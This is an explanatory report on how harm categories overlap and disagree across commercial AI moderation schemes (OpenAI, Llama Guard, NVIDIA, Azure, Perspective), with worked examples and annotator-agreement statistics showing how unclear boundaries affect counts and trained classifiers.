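# Overlapping and inconsistent harm categories in commercial AI moderation

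## What is a harm taxonomy, and how can its categories overlap?

A harm taxonomy, or scheme, is a list of named and defined categories of harmful content that a company uses to label content or act on it. Typical categories are hate, harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Social media platforms apply these lists to posts, and AI companies apply them to what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited 17 schemes, most of them for AI systems, and counted 174 categories. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety had four, and KORA, a child-safety benchmark, had 26.

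Two categories overlap when some content fits both definitions. A threat to burn down a synagogue is both violent and hateful, so if a taxonomy has a category for each, someone has to decide whether the threat goes in one or both. How much that decision matters depends on what the company does with the label.

### From a written policy to a published figure

A harm taxonomy is the set of labels, with their definitions, in a company's moderation policy, the written rules on what the company does not allow. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, divide a policy into labels (what to look for), a rationale (why it matters) and details on scope and exceptions (how to decide). They counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,300 in Meta's.

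Annotators then read examples and assign categories to them, and engineers use the results to train a classifier, a model that predicts the categories of new content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for an early version of its moderation system. The team defined five top-level categories, sampled real traffic, and held regular calibration sessions on examples that annotators and auditors had labelled differently. After each session, they made the instructions more precise.

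This kind of classifier scores content for each category, usually between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold and treats anything above it as a violation. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also more innocent content. The company then acts on the violation, for example by blocking a message, sending it to a human reviewer or suspending an account. Finally, it counts its decisions by category and reports them to the public or to a regulator.

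The score measures confidence but is easily mistaken for a measure of severity. Google's *Safety settings* page, written for developers who use its Gemini models, explains that the filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though many readers would find the second worse.

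Many companies use a classifier built by someone else, such as a moderation API or a guard model. A moderation API is a hosted service that returns category flags or scores for a piece of content. OpenAI's returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories, plus an overall flag that is positive if any category is flagged. A guard model checks whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy, and often identifies which category of violation it falls under.

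When Chance and Chang (2026) tried to compare several guard models in *Policy Over Purpose*, they found that the models' outputs differ considerably. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and a hazard category. Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates a single written policy, which the developer supplies. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained on data sorted into 13 kinds of harm, but it returns only three yes-or-no answers and no category. A company that relied on WildGuard alone could count its harmful prompts but could not sort them by kind of harm.

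### Four measures

Precision (P) is the share of flags that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of true cases that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance: κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance.

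Bluesky's own moderation system shows why precision and recall should be reported together. On a random sample of posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured its precision at 1.00, its recall at 0.12 and its F1 at 0.22. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed roughly seven in eight violations. Accuracy alone would have hidden this because harmful content is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's traffic, so a classifier that never flagged self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. Rarity also inflates raw agreement between annotators. Two people who each flag 3% of posts at random will agree on about 94% of them, so agreement is measured with kappa, which corrects for chance.

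Kappa can also vary a lot within one project. When two members of the Bluesky team independently labelled 4,000 posts, their kappa was 0.81, which is high. Later, two team members reviewed posts that two AI models had labelled differently and judged which model had decided better. Their kappa on this task was only 0.27. The difference arose because this selection picked out hard posts. Two people can have a high kappa overall and still agree very weakly on borderline posts.

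### One label or several

A single-label scheme assigns each item exactly one category, while a multi-label scheme can assign any number. With 13 harm categories and a "safe" option, a single-label annotator chooses from 14 answers, while a multi-label annotator chooses from 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations of harm categories.

Some systems require one label and allow more. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used 13 harm categories, requiring a primary category for each harmful video and allowing one secondary category. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) first classifies a message as safe or unsafe, then assigns any number of 14 harm types, which a company can use to route the message and keep an audit log.

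*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) notes that harmful content in general often belongs in several categories at once, which is an argument for giving it several labels. A single label records only which harm the annotator found most prominent. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a set of toxic prompts. One prompt was labeled only Illegal Activity, although Child Exploitation also applied, and a model trained on such labels missed the second harm. Single labels also distort testing, because a correct detection counts as a false positive if the annotator left that harm out.

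### No overlaps and no gaps

The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require categories at the same level to be mutually exclusive, so that no item belongs to more than one, and exhaustive, so that every item belongs to at least one. If C₁, …, Cₙ are the sets of content that the category definitions cover, exclusivity means that Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ is empty for every pair of different categories, and exhaustiveness means that the union of all the sets contains everything the scheme is meant to cover.

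Whether a taxonomy's categories overlap is a separate question from whether they cover every harm. A list of "spam" and "threats against a named person" has almost no overlap but leaves out nearly all other harms. A list of "illegal content", "harmful but legal content" and "violent content" covers all harmful content, but its third category overlaps both of the others.

Developers of harm taxonomies may aim for exhaustive categories or mutually exclusive ones. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of moderation systems, uses 11 categories meant to be exhaustive and balanced. They include both Cyber and Illegal Activities, and going by the names alone, a request for ransomware fits either. Markov and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's categories "as mutually exclusive as possible" because ambiguity makes annotators inconsistent.

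A long list of harm categories can still leave gaps. Egal and Taskin audited 174 categories and found 144 with definitions clear enough to code. None of the 144 covered a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. Several of the schemes include child abuse, but as something a model must not encourage or a user must not request. A new category would close this gap but could also create new overlaps, because a list of n categories has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and any pair may overlap. OpenAI's 13 categories form 78 pairs, and KORA's 26 form 325.

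An easier way to close gaps is to add a residual category for whatever the other categories do not cover. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) does this in its *International Classification of Crime for Statistical Purposes* (2015), where the last of 11 top-level categories is "Other criminal acts not elsewhere classified". To prevent overlaps, UNODC specifies in detail what each category includes and excludes, and uses tags for features that cut across categories. For example, fraud committed with a computer is classified as fraud and tagged as cybercrime. This works as a precedence rule, which determines the category when several apply, and the tag preserves the information about the computer that would otherwise be lost.

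The UN Statistics Division exempts "analytical" classifications, which usually do not serve official statistics, from the rule that each item must fit only one category. An item may fit several places, and users put it where their purpose requires. A harm taxonomy that only routes messages to the right reviewer looks much like an analytical classification. Once a company publishes counts from the same taxonomy, the one-category rule seems the right one to apply.

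### How boundaries go wrong

The simplest boundary fault is nesting, where one category lies wholly inside another. OpenAI lists "harassment" and "harassment/threatening", and, as the slash indicates, everything in the narrower category also meets the definition of the wider one. Nesting is normal between levels of a hierarchy, but it causes problems when wide and narrow categories appear in one flat list. OpenAI's 2022 classifier predicted five top-level categories and three severe subcategories of those five, so adding up the eight totals would have counted content in the severe subcategories twice.

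Categories can also overlap because a scheme sorts content by more than one criterion. UNODC notes that one can sort offences by policy area, target, seriousness or means. Harm taxonomies tend to mix such criteria, defining hate by its target, violence by the act and "illicit" content by its legality. One message can then fit several categories even if every definition is clear. For example, a Bluesky user posted a crude sexual insult that named Christ. One AI model labelled it "intolerance" because of whom it targeted, and another labelled it "rude" because of its language. Of the two people who reviewed the decisions, one accepted both labels and the other preferred "intolerance".

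Designers can keep severity separate from the list of harm categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with 490 fine-grained categories and a separate set of risk tiers, from "critical" down to "sensitive". The developers use the tiers to decide how to compose the training data and how much harmless content to allow for near each harm, but the model's output never includes the tiers.

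Two categories sometimes overlap because their definitions share a clause. In OpenAI's list, "self-harm" and "self-harm/instructions" both cover content that encourages self-harm, and the second also covers content that gives instructions. A post that urges readers to hurt themselves without telling them how meets both definitions, although the second category's name suggests that it covers only instructions.

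A residual category, such as "Other", can take content away from specific ones. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* catalogues 26 schemes, including one that Anthropic used when it had people attack its models to find weaknesses. That scheme's 20 tags include "Fraud & deception", "Non-violent unethical behaviour (e.g. lying, cheating)" and "Other". An annotator could justify any of these three tags for a request for help lying on an insurance claim. Annotators are likely to make this worse by using "Other" for cases they find hard to place. UN statisticians advise against doing this with vague survey answers, and recommend using the broader category that the information supports.

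The last kind of fault appears only when someone compares two schemes and finds that the same category name covers different content in each. In November 2025, Google defined "hate speech" for Gemini developers as rude, disrespectful or profane content, a definition it has since rewritten. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the July 2026 documentation for its cloud customers, defines hate speech as harmful comments that target identity. Categories can also differ in content because designers group harms differently. One scheme in the Ai2 catalogue includes self-harm in "Abuse, Violence and Threat", so its total for violence would not be comparable with one from OpenAI's API, where self-harm is a separate category.

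### When overlap does damage

Suppose annotators label 1,000 messages using a form that allows more than one label per message. They mark 60 messages as hate and 50 as violence, including 20 marked as both. Hate then makes up 6% of the sample and violence 5%, and 9% of the messages have at least one of the two labels. This overlap isn't a problem as long as readers know that they can't add the 6% and 5% to get the total.

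If the annotators' form accepts only one answer, each of the 20 shared messages must be labeled either hate or violence. The count for hate can then be anywhere from 40 to 60, depending on annotators' habits that may not be written down. Two teams with opposite habits would report hate at 4% and 6% for the same messages, and would give engineers contradictory training examples. If the company warns users for hate and suspends them for violence, the annotator's habit also determines the penalty for a shared message.

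A multi-label form reliably records overlapping harms only if annotators fill it in consistently. If an annotator ticks "hate" and moves on without considering the other categories, later users of the data can't tell whether the empty "violence" box means "no" or "did not check".

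## Where do the main commercial schemes overlap and disagree?

OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Jigsaw each publish a list of the harms that their moderation tools detect. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its moderation API, defines 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) repeats the definitions and adds an accuracy figure for each category. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines 14 categories for its guard model, Llama Guard 4. NVIDIA uses 22 categories from *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines four for Azure AI Content Safety.

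Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective API, which scores online comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists toxicity as the API's main attribute, along with six others. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but many published studies and benchmarks rely on its scores.

The schemes disagree partly because the companies built these tools for different jobs. Perspective's attributes describe how a comment might affect a discussion. Meta's definitions describe what an AI model shouldn't write (nearly all begin "AI models should not create content"), although developers also use Llama Guard to check what users type. OpenAI and Microsoft define kinds of content, whoever wrote it.

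All five schemes allow a message to have more than one category, so the tool doesn't have to pick one when categories overlap. The overlap still affects which messages a count of "harassment" or "violence" includes. The table shows where each scheme puts seven common kinds of harm.

| Harm | OpenAI | Llama Guard 4 | NVIDIA | Azure | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | hate; hate/threatening | Hate | Hate/Identity Hate | Hate and Fairness | Identity attack |
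| Harassment | harassment; harassment/threatening | No category | Harassment | Hate and Fairness; bullying also under Violence and Self-Harm | Insult; Toxicity |
| Threats | harassment/threatening; hate/threatening | No category | Threat | Violence; Hate and Fairness if aimed at an identity group | Threat |
| Violence | violence; violence/graphic | Violent Crimes | Violence | Violence | No category apart from Threat |
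| Self-harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Self-Harm | Suicide and Self Harm | Self-Harm | No category |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | Sexual Content; Sex Crimes; Child Exploitation | Sexual; Sexual Minor | Sexual | Sexually explicit |
| Crime | illicit; illicit/violent | Violent Crimes; Non-Violent Crimes; Sex Crimes | Criminal Planning/Confessions; Illegal Activity; Fraud/Deception; several others | No general category | No category |

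### Hate and harassment

OpenAI defines harassment as harassing language "towards any target". This definition is partly circular, and the target can be a religious group or one person. The hate category is narrower because it covers only hateful content about race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. OpenAI classifies hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

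The chess-player rule doesn't settle whether hateful content about a protected group is also harassment. Read literally, "any target" includes protected groups, so every hateful message about Muslims or disabled people belongs in both categories. A developer could also read the rule as putting hateful content about protected groups only under hate, and such content about anyone else under harassment. That reading fits OpenAI's 2022 aim of making its categories as mutually exclusive as possible, but the literal reading fits the wording better. On a forum where most of the abuse is racist, the two readings would give very different totals for harassment.

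Llama Guard 4 has no harassment category. Its Hate category covers content hateful toward people because of a protected characteristic, and the word "harassment" appears only under Sex Crimes, with groping as the example. If someone tells a colleague that she is useless and that nobody in the office can stand her, OpenAI's harassment category covers the message, but none of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories clearly does. Defamation comes closest, but it requires a verifiably false statement.

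Microsoft treats hate and harassment as one category, Hate and Fairness. The definition covers attacks on people because of "differentiating attributes", such as race, religion, disability and body size. The list of attributes ends with "Harassment and bullying", which is a behaviour. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity hate, "I hate you! You are so stupid.", mentions no identity. A company that switched from OpenAI's API to Microsoft's could therefore see its hate figures rise because ordinary insults would now count as hate.

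Microsoft's low level for hate also includes "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups. By that definition, a message defending a minority could be rated low instead of safe. Anyone who counts every rating above safe as hate speech would then also count some messages that oppose it.

NVIDIA separates hate from harassment, but the definitions overlap. Harassment includes singling people out because of characteristics such as race, religion, pregnancy or being over 40. Hate includes text that is distasteful, offensive or hateful and causes others "to feel grief, anger, or fear". Most harassment and most threats would also cause these feelings.

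Perspective's definitions are shorter and overlap more. An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity. An insult is an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or a group, so nearly every identity attack is also an insult. Toxicity covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) criticises Jigsaw for never explaining how the attributes differ, how they relate to toxicity, or whether together they cover all of it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), an audit of five commercial APIs, treats toxicity as broader than hate speech because it also includes offensive language that targets no particular group.

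The schemes also disagree about whom hate can target. One of Microsoft's examples of medium-severity hate begins "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers." Age isn't on OpenAI's list, so if the sentence is hateful, the chess-player rule makes it harassment. Age isn't on Meta's list of protected characteristics either, but Meta separately covers content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", whether or not it targets a protected group, so the example fits Llama Guard's Hate category. NVIDIA's Hate definition includes prejudice against any group protected by law in Germany, the UK, the US or any other country, and American and British law both restrict age discrimination at work. NVIDIA's Harassment definition names age directly.

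Researchers can miss such differences when they match categories by name or general meaning. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark for hate speech detectors, used Perspective's identity attack score and OpenAI's hate score as measures of the same thing. That's reasonable for abuse about religion, which both definitions cover, but Perspective's definition could also apply to abuse about age, which OpenAI's does not cover.

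### Threats and violence

OpenAI's violence category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", regardless of purpose, tone or setting. It therefore includes a war novel, a news report about a fatal earthquake and a post celebrating a murder. In OpenAI's sample output, the model flagged a frame from a war movie for violence, with a score of about 0.86, but not for violence/graphic, which scored about 0.38. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, so the broad definition is less of a problem for deciding what to block than for measuring how much harmful content a site has. A high violence total could come from a site full of threats or from one about military history.

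Threats may not fit the violence category very well, because a threat like "You'll be sorry when I find you" depicts no death, violence or injury. OpenAI has a separate subcategory, harassment/threatening, for harassment that "also includes violence or serious harm towards any target", and a matching subcategory of hate. Both definitions cover more than threats. Mocking a woman for having been beaten by her husband fits the first, even though the writer isn't threatening her.

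Microsoft defines violence more broadly still, as language about physical actions intended to hurt, damage or kill "someone or something", and includes descriptions of weapons. It uses severity levels to separate harmful content from harmless content. On its scale of 0 to 7, the examples include an advertisement for toy water guns at level 0, threats of violent acts at level 4, and a plan to bomb a hospital at level 7. Calls for violence against identity groups also appear at the high end of Hate and Fairness, so a threat against a mosque falls into two categories, possibly with different severities.

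Meta's Violent Crimes category covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" violent crime. It leaves out depictions, so the war movie that OpenAI flags would fit none of Meta's categories. An ordinary threat is harder to place. A man who writes that he will break his neighbour's arm is announcing a crime, but whether he is also encouraging or excusing it depends on how broadly a reader interprets those verbs. The category also lists hate crimes as an example, so urging people to attack members of a religion fits both Violent Crimes and Hate.

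NVIDIA's Violence category covers help with planning violence, encouragement of it, and unpleasantly vivid descriptions of it, but allows discussion of historical violence. A separate Threat category covers messages that express an intent to harm, intimidate people or put them in fear of injury. Threat also includes helping to plan an injury, which Violence already covers.

One example in *AEGIS2.0* shows that the written definitions don't fully determine the labels. A prompt about how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught is labeled Guns/Illegal Weapons and Criminal Planning/Confessions. It isn't labeled Violence, although sending someone a bomb would seem to be planning violence.

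Perspective's only attribute for violence is Threat, which Jigsaw defines as describing an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on an individual or group. Perspective has no attribute for depictions of violence, so a count of its threat flags covers a much narrower range of content than a count of OpenAI's violence flags.

### Self-harm

OpenAI has three self-harm categories. The main one covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and self-harm/intent covers content in which people say they are hurting themselves or intend to. Self-harm/instructions overlaps with the main category because it also covers content that encourages self-harm.

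The definitions don't guarantee that everything under self-harm/intent or self-harm/instructions also falls under self-harm, although the slash suggests it does. Someone who writes "I'm going to hurt myself tonight" clearly expresses intent but isn't promoting or encouraging self-harm, and it's debatable whether one sentence about the future depicts it. A list of methods with no encouragement fits self-harm/instructions without clearly fitting the main category. A developer who checks only the main self-harm flag, assuming that it includes the other two, could miss people who are asking for help. This risk comes from the definitions, and the model may or may not behave that way in practice.

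The violence category also overlaps with self-harm, because a depiction of suicide is a depiction of death. Microsoft has a similar overlap, listing "Bullying and intimidation" under both self-harm and violence. Its medium-severity example is a message telling the reader to kill themselves because they are worthless. That message fits OpenAI's definitions of harassment, self-harm and self-harm/instructions.

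The schemes differ most over people who say they are at risk of self-harm. NVIDIA's category includes "confessions or intent of self harm". One of Microsoft's low-severity examples is a person who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. OpenAI gives such disclosures their own category. Llama Guard 4's Self-Harm category covers content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm, so it does not include a plea for help.

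Under Meta's earlier scheme, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a reply to someone who expressed an intent to harm themselves was a violation if it didn't link to appropriate health resources, even if it was entirely supportive. Meta's current definition has no such rule.

OpenAI's self-harm/intent flag is meant to isolate users who are in danger of hurting themselves. Azure's and NVIDIA's categories combine these users with people who encourage others to hurt themselves, so anyone using the totals to track how many users are in danger can't tell which group is growing.

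### Sexual content and crime

OpenAI defines sexual content as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness. Its sexual/minors subcategory covers sexual content that includes someone under 18. A court report describing the abuse of a child arguably falls outside both, because the subcategory depends on the main definition and the report wasn't written to arouse. Microsoft's Sexual category covers language about anatomy, romantic relationships and sexual acts, including assaults, and also lists child abuse and grooming. It has no test of purpose, so the court report fits easily, though perhaps at a low severity.

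Meta divides sexual material among three categories. Sexual Content covers nudity and erotic descriptions, Sex Crimes covers content that enables, encourages or excuses crimes such as rape and trafficking, and Child Exploitation covers child nudity and the sexual abuse of children. An erotic story that excuses rape fits both Sexual Content and Sex Crimes. Content that encourages the sexual abuse of a child fits Child Exploitation, but it could also fit Violent Crimes, which includes "child abuse" among its examples.

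The schemes differ even more on crime. Azure and Perspective have no general category for it, so a guide to tax fraud fits neither scheme unless it contains something else, such as an insult. OpenAI's illicit category covers content that "gives advice or instruction" on committing illicit acts. But OpenAI's example of a phrase that would fit, "how to shoplift", sounds like a request for advice, which suggests a wider category than the definition does. The illicit/violent subcategory adds references to violence or to procuring a weapon, so it overlaps with the violence category whenever the instructions describe an injury.

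Meta's first attempt in 2023 had a more explicit way of handling crime. Inan and colleagues defined six categories:

- Violence & Hate
- Sexual Content
- Guns & Illegal Weapons
- Regulated or Controlled Substances
- Suicide & Self Harm
- Criminal Planning

Criminal Planning covered "miscellaneous" criminal activity, and Inan and colleagues applied it only to items that couldn't be read as violating any other category. A request for help stealing a gun, for example, would go under Guns & Illegal Weapons even though it involves theft.

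The rule is clear but difficult to apply strictly, because much content can also be read as violating another category. Inan and colleagues gave kidnapping as an example of Criminal Planning, but kidnapping usually involves violence, and the scheme already covered help with planning violence under Violence & Hate. If kidnapping falls under Violence & Hate, the precedence rule removes it from Criminal Planning.

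Criminal Planning, the residual category, was also the largest. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks models to find their weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and marked 6,769 as unsafe. It put 3,915 of those, or 58%, under Criminal Planning and only 89 under Suicide & Self Harm. The totals don't show why Criminal Planning was so common. The prompts came from a dataset of harmful requests that Anthropic had collected, which may simply have contained many questions about theft and fraud. The annotators may also have used Criminal Planning as a default, regardless of the rule.

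Llama Guard 4 has no residual category. Meta moved kidnapping to Violent Crimes and arson to Non-Violent Crimes, which also covers burglary, vandalism and robbery. Unlike theft, robbery involves force or the threat of force, so a request for help robbing a shop could fit either Violent Crimes or Non-Violent Crimes. Hacking and malware also come under Non-Violent Crimes, but they overlap with Code Interpreter Abuse, which covers attempts to make an AI system's coding tool attack other systems or escape its restrictions.

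NVIDIA kept an Other category and used it to find new ones. If none of the 12 core categories fitted, annotators chose Other and either picked from a list of further hazards or described the hazard in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues then grouped these answers into nine finer categories, such as Illegal Activity, Fraud/Deception and Malware, which brought the total to 22, including Other. This method can find harms that nobody thought of in advance, but the nine additions appear only as names in the instructions for NVIDIA's model, while the core categories have long descriptions. "Illegal Activity" sounds as though it includes nearly everything in Criminal Planning/Confessions, and "Immoral/Unethical" could include almost anything on the list.

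### One message under five schemes

Suppose a woman receives this message from a colleague: "People of your religion deserve a beating." It expresses hostility toward a religious group and approval of violence against its members, and it is addressed to one of them. It contains no slur, description of an injury or stated plan to carry out the beating.

The following readings apply the published definitions, and a classifier might return something else.

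Under OpenAI's scheme, the message clearly fits hate, because religion is on the list. It also fits harassment if "any target" has its ordinary meaning. It seems to fit hate/threatening, which requires hateful content that includes violence towards the targeted group, but it is unclear whether saying that people deserve violence "includes" violence or whether the content must threaten or describe it. The same doubt applies to harassment/threatening. Violence is the weakest fit, because the message mentions a beating without depicting one. Depending on how strictly someone reads the clauses, the message belongs in as few as one category, hate, or as many as five.

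The 2023 Llama Guard scheme classifies the message most simply. Its Violence & Hate category covers both encouraging violence and voicing hateful sentiments about religion, so the message belongs there on either ground. The precedence rule excludes it from Criminal Planning, even if someone regards it as condoning assault. The disadvantage is that the label doesn't record whether the problem was the violence, the hatred or both.

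The message fits Llama Guard 4's Hate category and might also fit Violent Crimes. Meta lists assault, battery and hate crimes as violent crimes, and claiming that people deserve a beating arguably excuses one. Meta's own documentation uses the verb "excuses", but the Llama Guard 4 model card that NVIDIA hosts uses "endorse". The difference matters because a reader could think that the message endorses a beating, excuses one, or only expresses contempt in violent language. It makes no difference that the sender addressed the woman personally, because Meta has no category for harassment or threats.

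NVIDIA's definitions support the most labels. The message expresses a hateful sentiment based on religion (Hate/Identity Hate) and is derogatory to an individual over a protected characteristic (Harassment). It arguably encourages violence (Violence) and condones criminal behaviour (Criminal Planning/Confessions). Threat also fits if the sender meant to frighten her, but that can't be determined from the words alone. NVIDIA told annotators to choose "the minimum set" of categories and to avoid overlaps where they could. This would rule out choosing all five, but Ghosh and colleagues give no order of precedence among them, so one annotator could defensibly choose only Hate/Identity Hate while another added Violence.

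Under Azure's categories, the message belongs in Hate and Fairness and probably in Violence, but its severity is harder to judge. It resembles Microsoft's examples for both level 3 of violence, "Some people just need to be slapped", and level 4, which starts "Victims of abuse deserve to be hit". Microsoft also offers a coarser scale, on which level 3 becomes 2 and level 4 remains 4, so the choice between them could decide whether a company's threshold catches the message as violence. On hate, the message falls somewhere around level 5, which includes intimidation and dehumanisation, or level 6, which includes appeals for action against identity groups.

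In Perspective, the message fits identity attack, insult and toxicity. Threat requires an intention to inflict harm, and the sender says that people deserve a beating but doesn't claim to intend one. A recipient might still see a threat if the sender were standing beside her desk, but the definition gives an annotator little help in deciding.

Every scheme has a category that covers the hatred in this message, but they disagree about the personal attack and the approval of violence. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Jigsaw count the personal attack separately, Microsoft puts it in the same category as the hatred, and Meta has no category for it. The approval of violence could add one or more labels in any of the current schemes, depending on a verb in the category's definition, such as "includes", "excuses" or "encourages".

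### Why the vendors chose these categories

Some of the differences are deliberate. Ghosh and colleagues explain that they separated harassment from hate to match NVIDIA's values on protected characteristics, and because customers might want to moderate each category on its own. They added confessions to criminal planning because people may tell a chatbot about crimes they have committed, and detecting this could help prevent worse ones. They also planned to limit overlap through clear guidance, quality control and a search for examples of under-represented categories.

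They also wanted to make evaluation simpler and more consistent, which worked against their other aim. To do this, they started with categories already used in OpenAI's API, Perspective, Llama Guard and a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. This helps explain why NVIDIA has Threat and Profanity, which match Perspective attributes, alongside Violence and Harassment, which match OpenAI's categories. Each source had divided up abusive language differently, and the combined list contains several of those divisions.

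OpenAI's list has grown since 2022, when it had no general crime category. Inan and colleagues counted 11 categories in the API in December 2023, and there are now 13. The additions cover more harms in finer detail, but they make OpenAI's original aim of exclusive categories harder to meet. Several of the overlaps described above involve added categories, such as harassment/threatening and self-harm/instructions.

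At Meta, Inan and colleagues made their own "sample taxonomy" for Llama Guard because "there is no one standard". They chose categories that developers of language models commonly considered, and didn't present the list as comprehensive. They also thought existing moderation tools were a poor fit for chatbots, partly because those tools enforced fixed policies and didn't distinguish the risks in a user's request from those in a model's answer. The categories are part of Llama Guard's instructions, so developers can replace them.

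Meta later based its categories on the MLCommons taxonomy, but they still changed between versions. Llama Guard 2 had 11 categories, according to its page in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and Llama Guard 3 had 14. Meta inserted Defamation in the middle of the list and renumbered everything after it. The model returns category codes, not names, and S10 changed from Self-Harm to Hate. A company that upgraded but still counted S10 as self-harm would have included hateful messages in its self-harm total.

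Software can guard against this by recording the category's name along with its code. The *Llama Guard* page in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail toolkit describes a version that does so for Llama Guard 3. But the toolkit can't recover categories that a model never returns. Its *Nemotron Content Safety* page covers a newer NVIDIA model that uses the 22-category scheme. The model judges whether the prompt and the response are harmful but doesn't report which categories applied.

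## How do unclear boundaries enter annotations and trained classifiers?

A classifier learns what counts as harassment mostly from labelled examples. If a definition leaves open whether a message is harassment or hate, the annotators have to decide, and the classifier learns from their decisions, including any inconsistencies.

### Annotators agree on harm more than on its category

Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, measured agreement between annotators on 24,051 Arabic prompts in seven harm categories. Some of the prompts were harmful and others were harmless questions on the same topics. Cohen's kappa was 0.88 for whether a prompt was safe and 0.81 for which category it belonged to. It also varied between categories:

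| Category | What the guidelines include | Prompts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Content | Sexually explicit or inappropriate requests | 6,561 | 0.89 |
| Fraud & Deception | Attempts at deception or criminal activity | 2,520 | 0.87 |
| Hate Speech | Biased or dehumanising statements | 1,347 | 0.84 |
| Self-Harming | Suicidal thoughts or intent to self-harm | 3,890 | 0.82 |
| Bullying | Insults or shaming, without real slurs | 2,168 | 0.79 |
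| Harming Others | Violence, or anything of a "harming nature" | 4,343 | 0.77 |
| Harassment | Intimidation, doxxing or targeted abuse | 3,222 | 0.72 |

Zaghouani and colleagues attribute the low scores at the bottom of the table to overlap between harassment, bullying and harming others. The definitions support this. A "harming nature" could describe nearly every category, and an insult aimed at one person is both bullying and targeted abuse. The annotators disagreed about a prompt on pushing a colleague on the stairs or hitting him, which could be Bullying or Harming Others. In another prompt that divided them, someone who has been insulted asks whether to hit the other person on the head or just insult him back. Its final label is Bullying, although hitting someone on the head is plainly violence.

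Hate Speech has the fewest prompts but a higher kappa than Harassment, which has more than twice as many, so rarity doesn't explain the order of the table.

Agreement would probably be lower on real messages, because the annotators wrote these prompts themselves, each for an assigned category, and a teammate checked whether the prompt belonged there. Someone assigned to write a harassment prompt will tend to write an obvious one, whereas people who harass others online aren't trying to fit a category. Even so, about 11% of the prompts needed discussion or a team leader's decision on the safety label, the category or the dialect.

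### Confirming a category instead of choosing one

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement on another collection of Arabic prompts, but its annotators had an easier task. The team took most of the prompts from existing datasets and converted the old labels to MLCommons's hazard categories. Two experts then independently reviewed a random sample of 500 prompts. They judged whether each prompt was harmful and, if it was, whether the proposed category was correct. They couldn't choose a different category, and a prompt whose category they rejected went to "Other".

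| Decision | Prompts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 500 | 94.4% | 0.820 |
| Is the proposed category correct? | 291 | 94.2% | 0.839 |
| Final label, combining both decisions | 500 | 91.0% | 0.888 |

If a prompt fits Hate and Violent Crimes equally well, two annotators who pick between them at random will agree half the time. If both are shown "Hate" as the proposed category, they can both correctly accept it and agree every time. The categories still overlap just as much, but the agreement rate no longer shows it. The shared suggestion could also lead both annotators to accept "Hate" when another category fits better.

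The sample for the category question also left out some prompts that may have been hard to place. Both experts considered 390 prompts harmful, but 99 of these were already in "Other", so they had no specific category to confirm.

The final label has the highest kappa, 0.888, even though the experts agreed on fewer prompts than they did for either separate question. This is because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Rearranging its formula gives pₑ = (p₀ − κ)/(1 − κ), which puts chance agreement at about 69% for the harmfulness question and only 20% for the final label, which has 12 possible values. Abdelnasser and colleagues warn against comparing these kappas directly. They also point out that the disagreements over category show only that one expert accepted a proposal and the other rejected it, not which category either would have chosen.

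It would be just as risky to conclude that their categories are clearer than those of Zaghouani and colleagues, whose annotators also checked prompts against an intended category. For a fair comparison, annotators would need to apply both sets of categories while seeing only the prompts.

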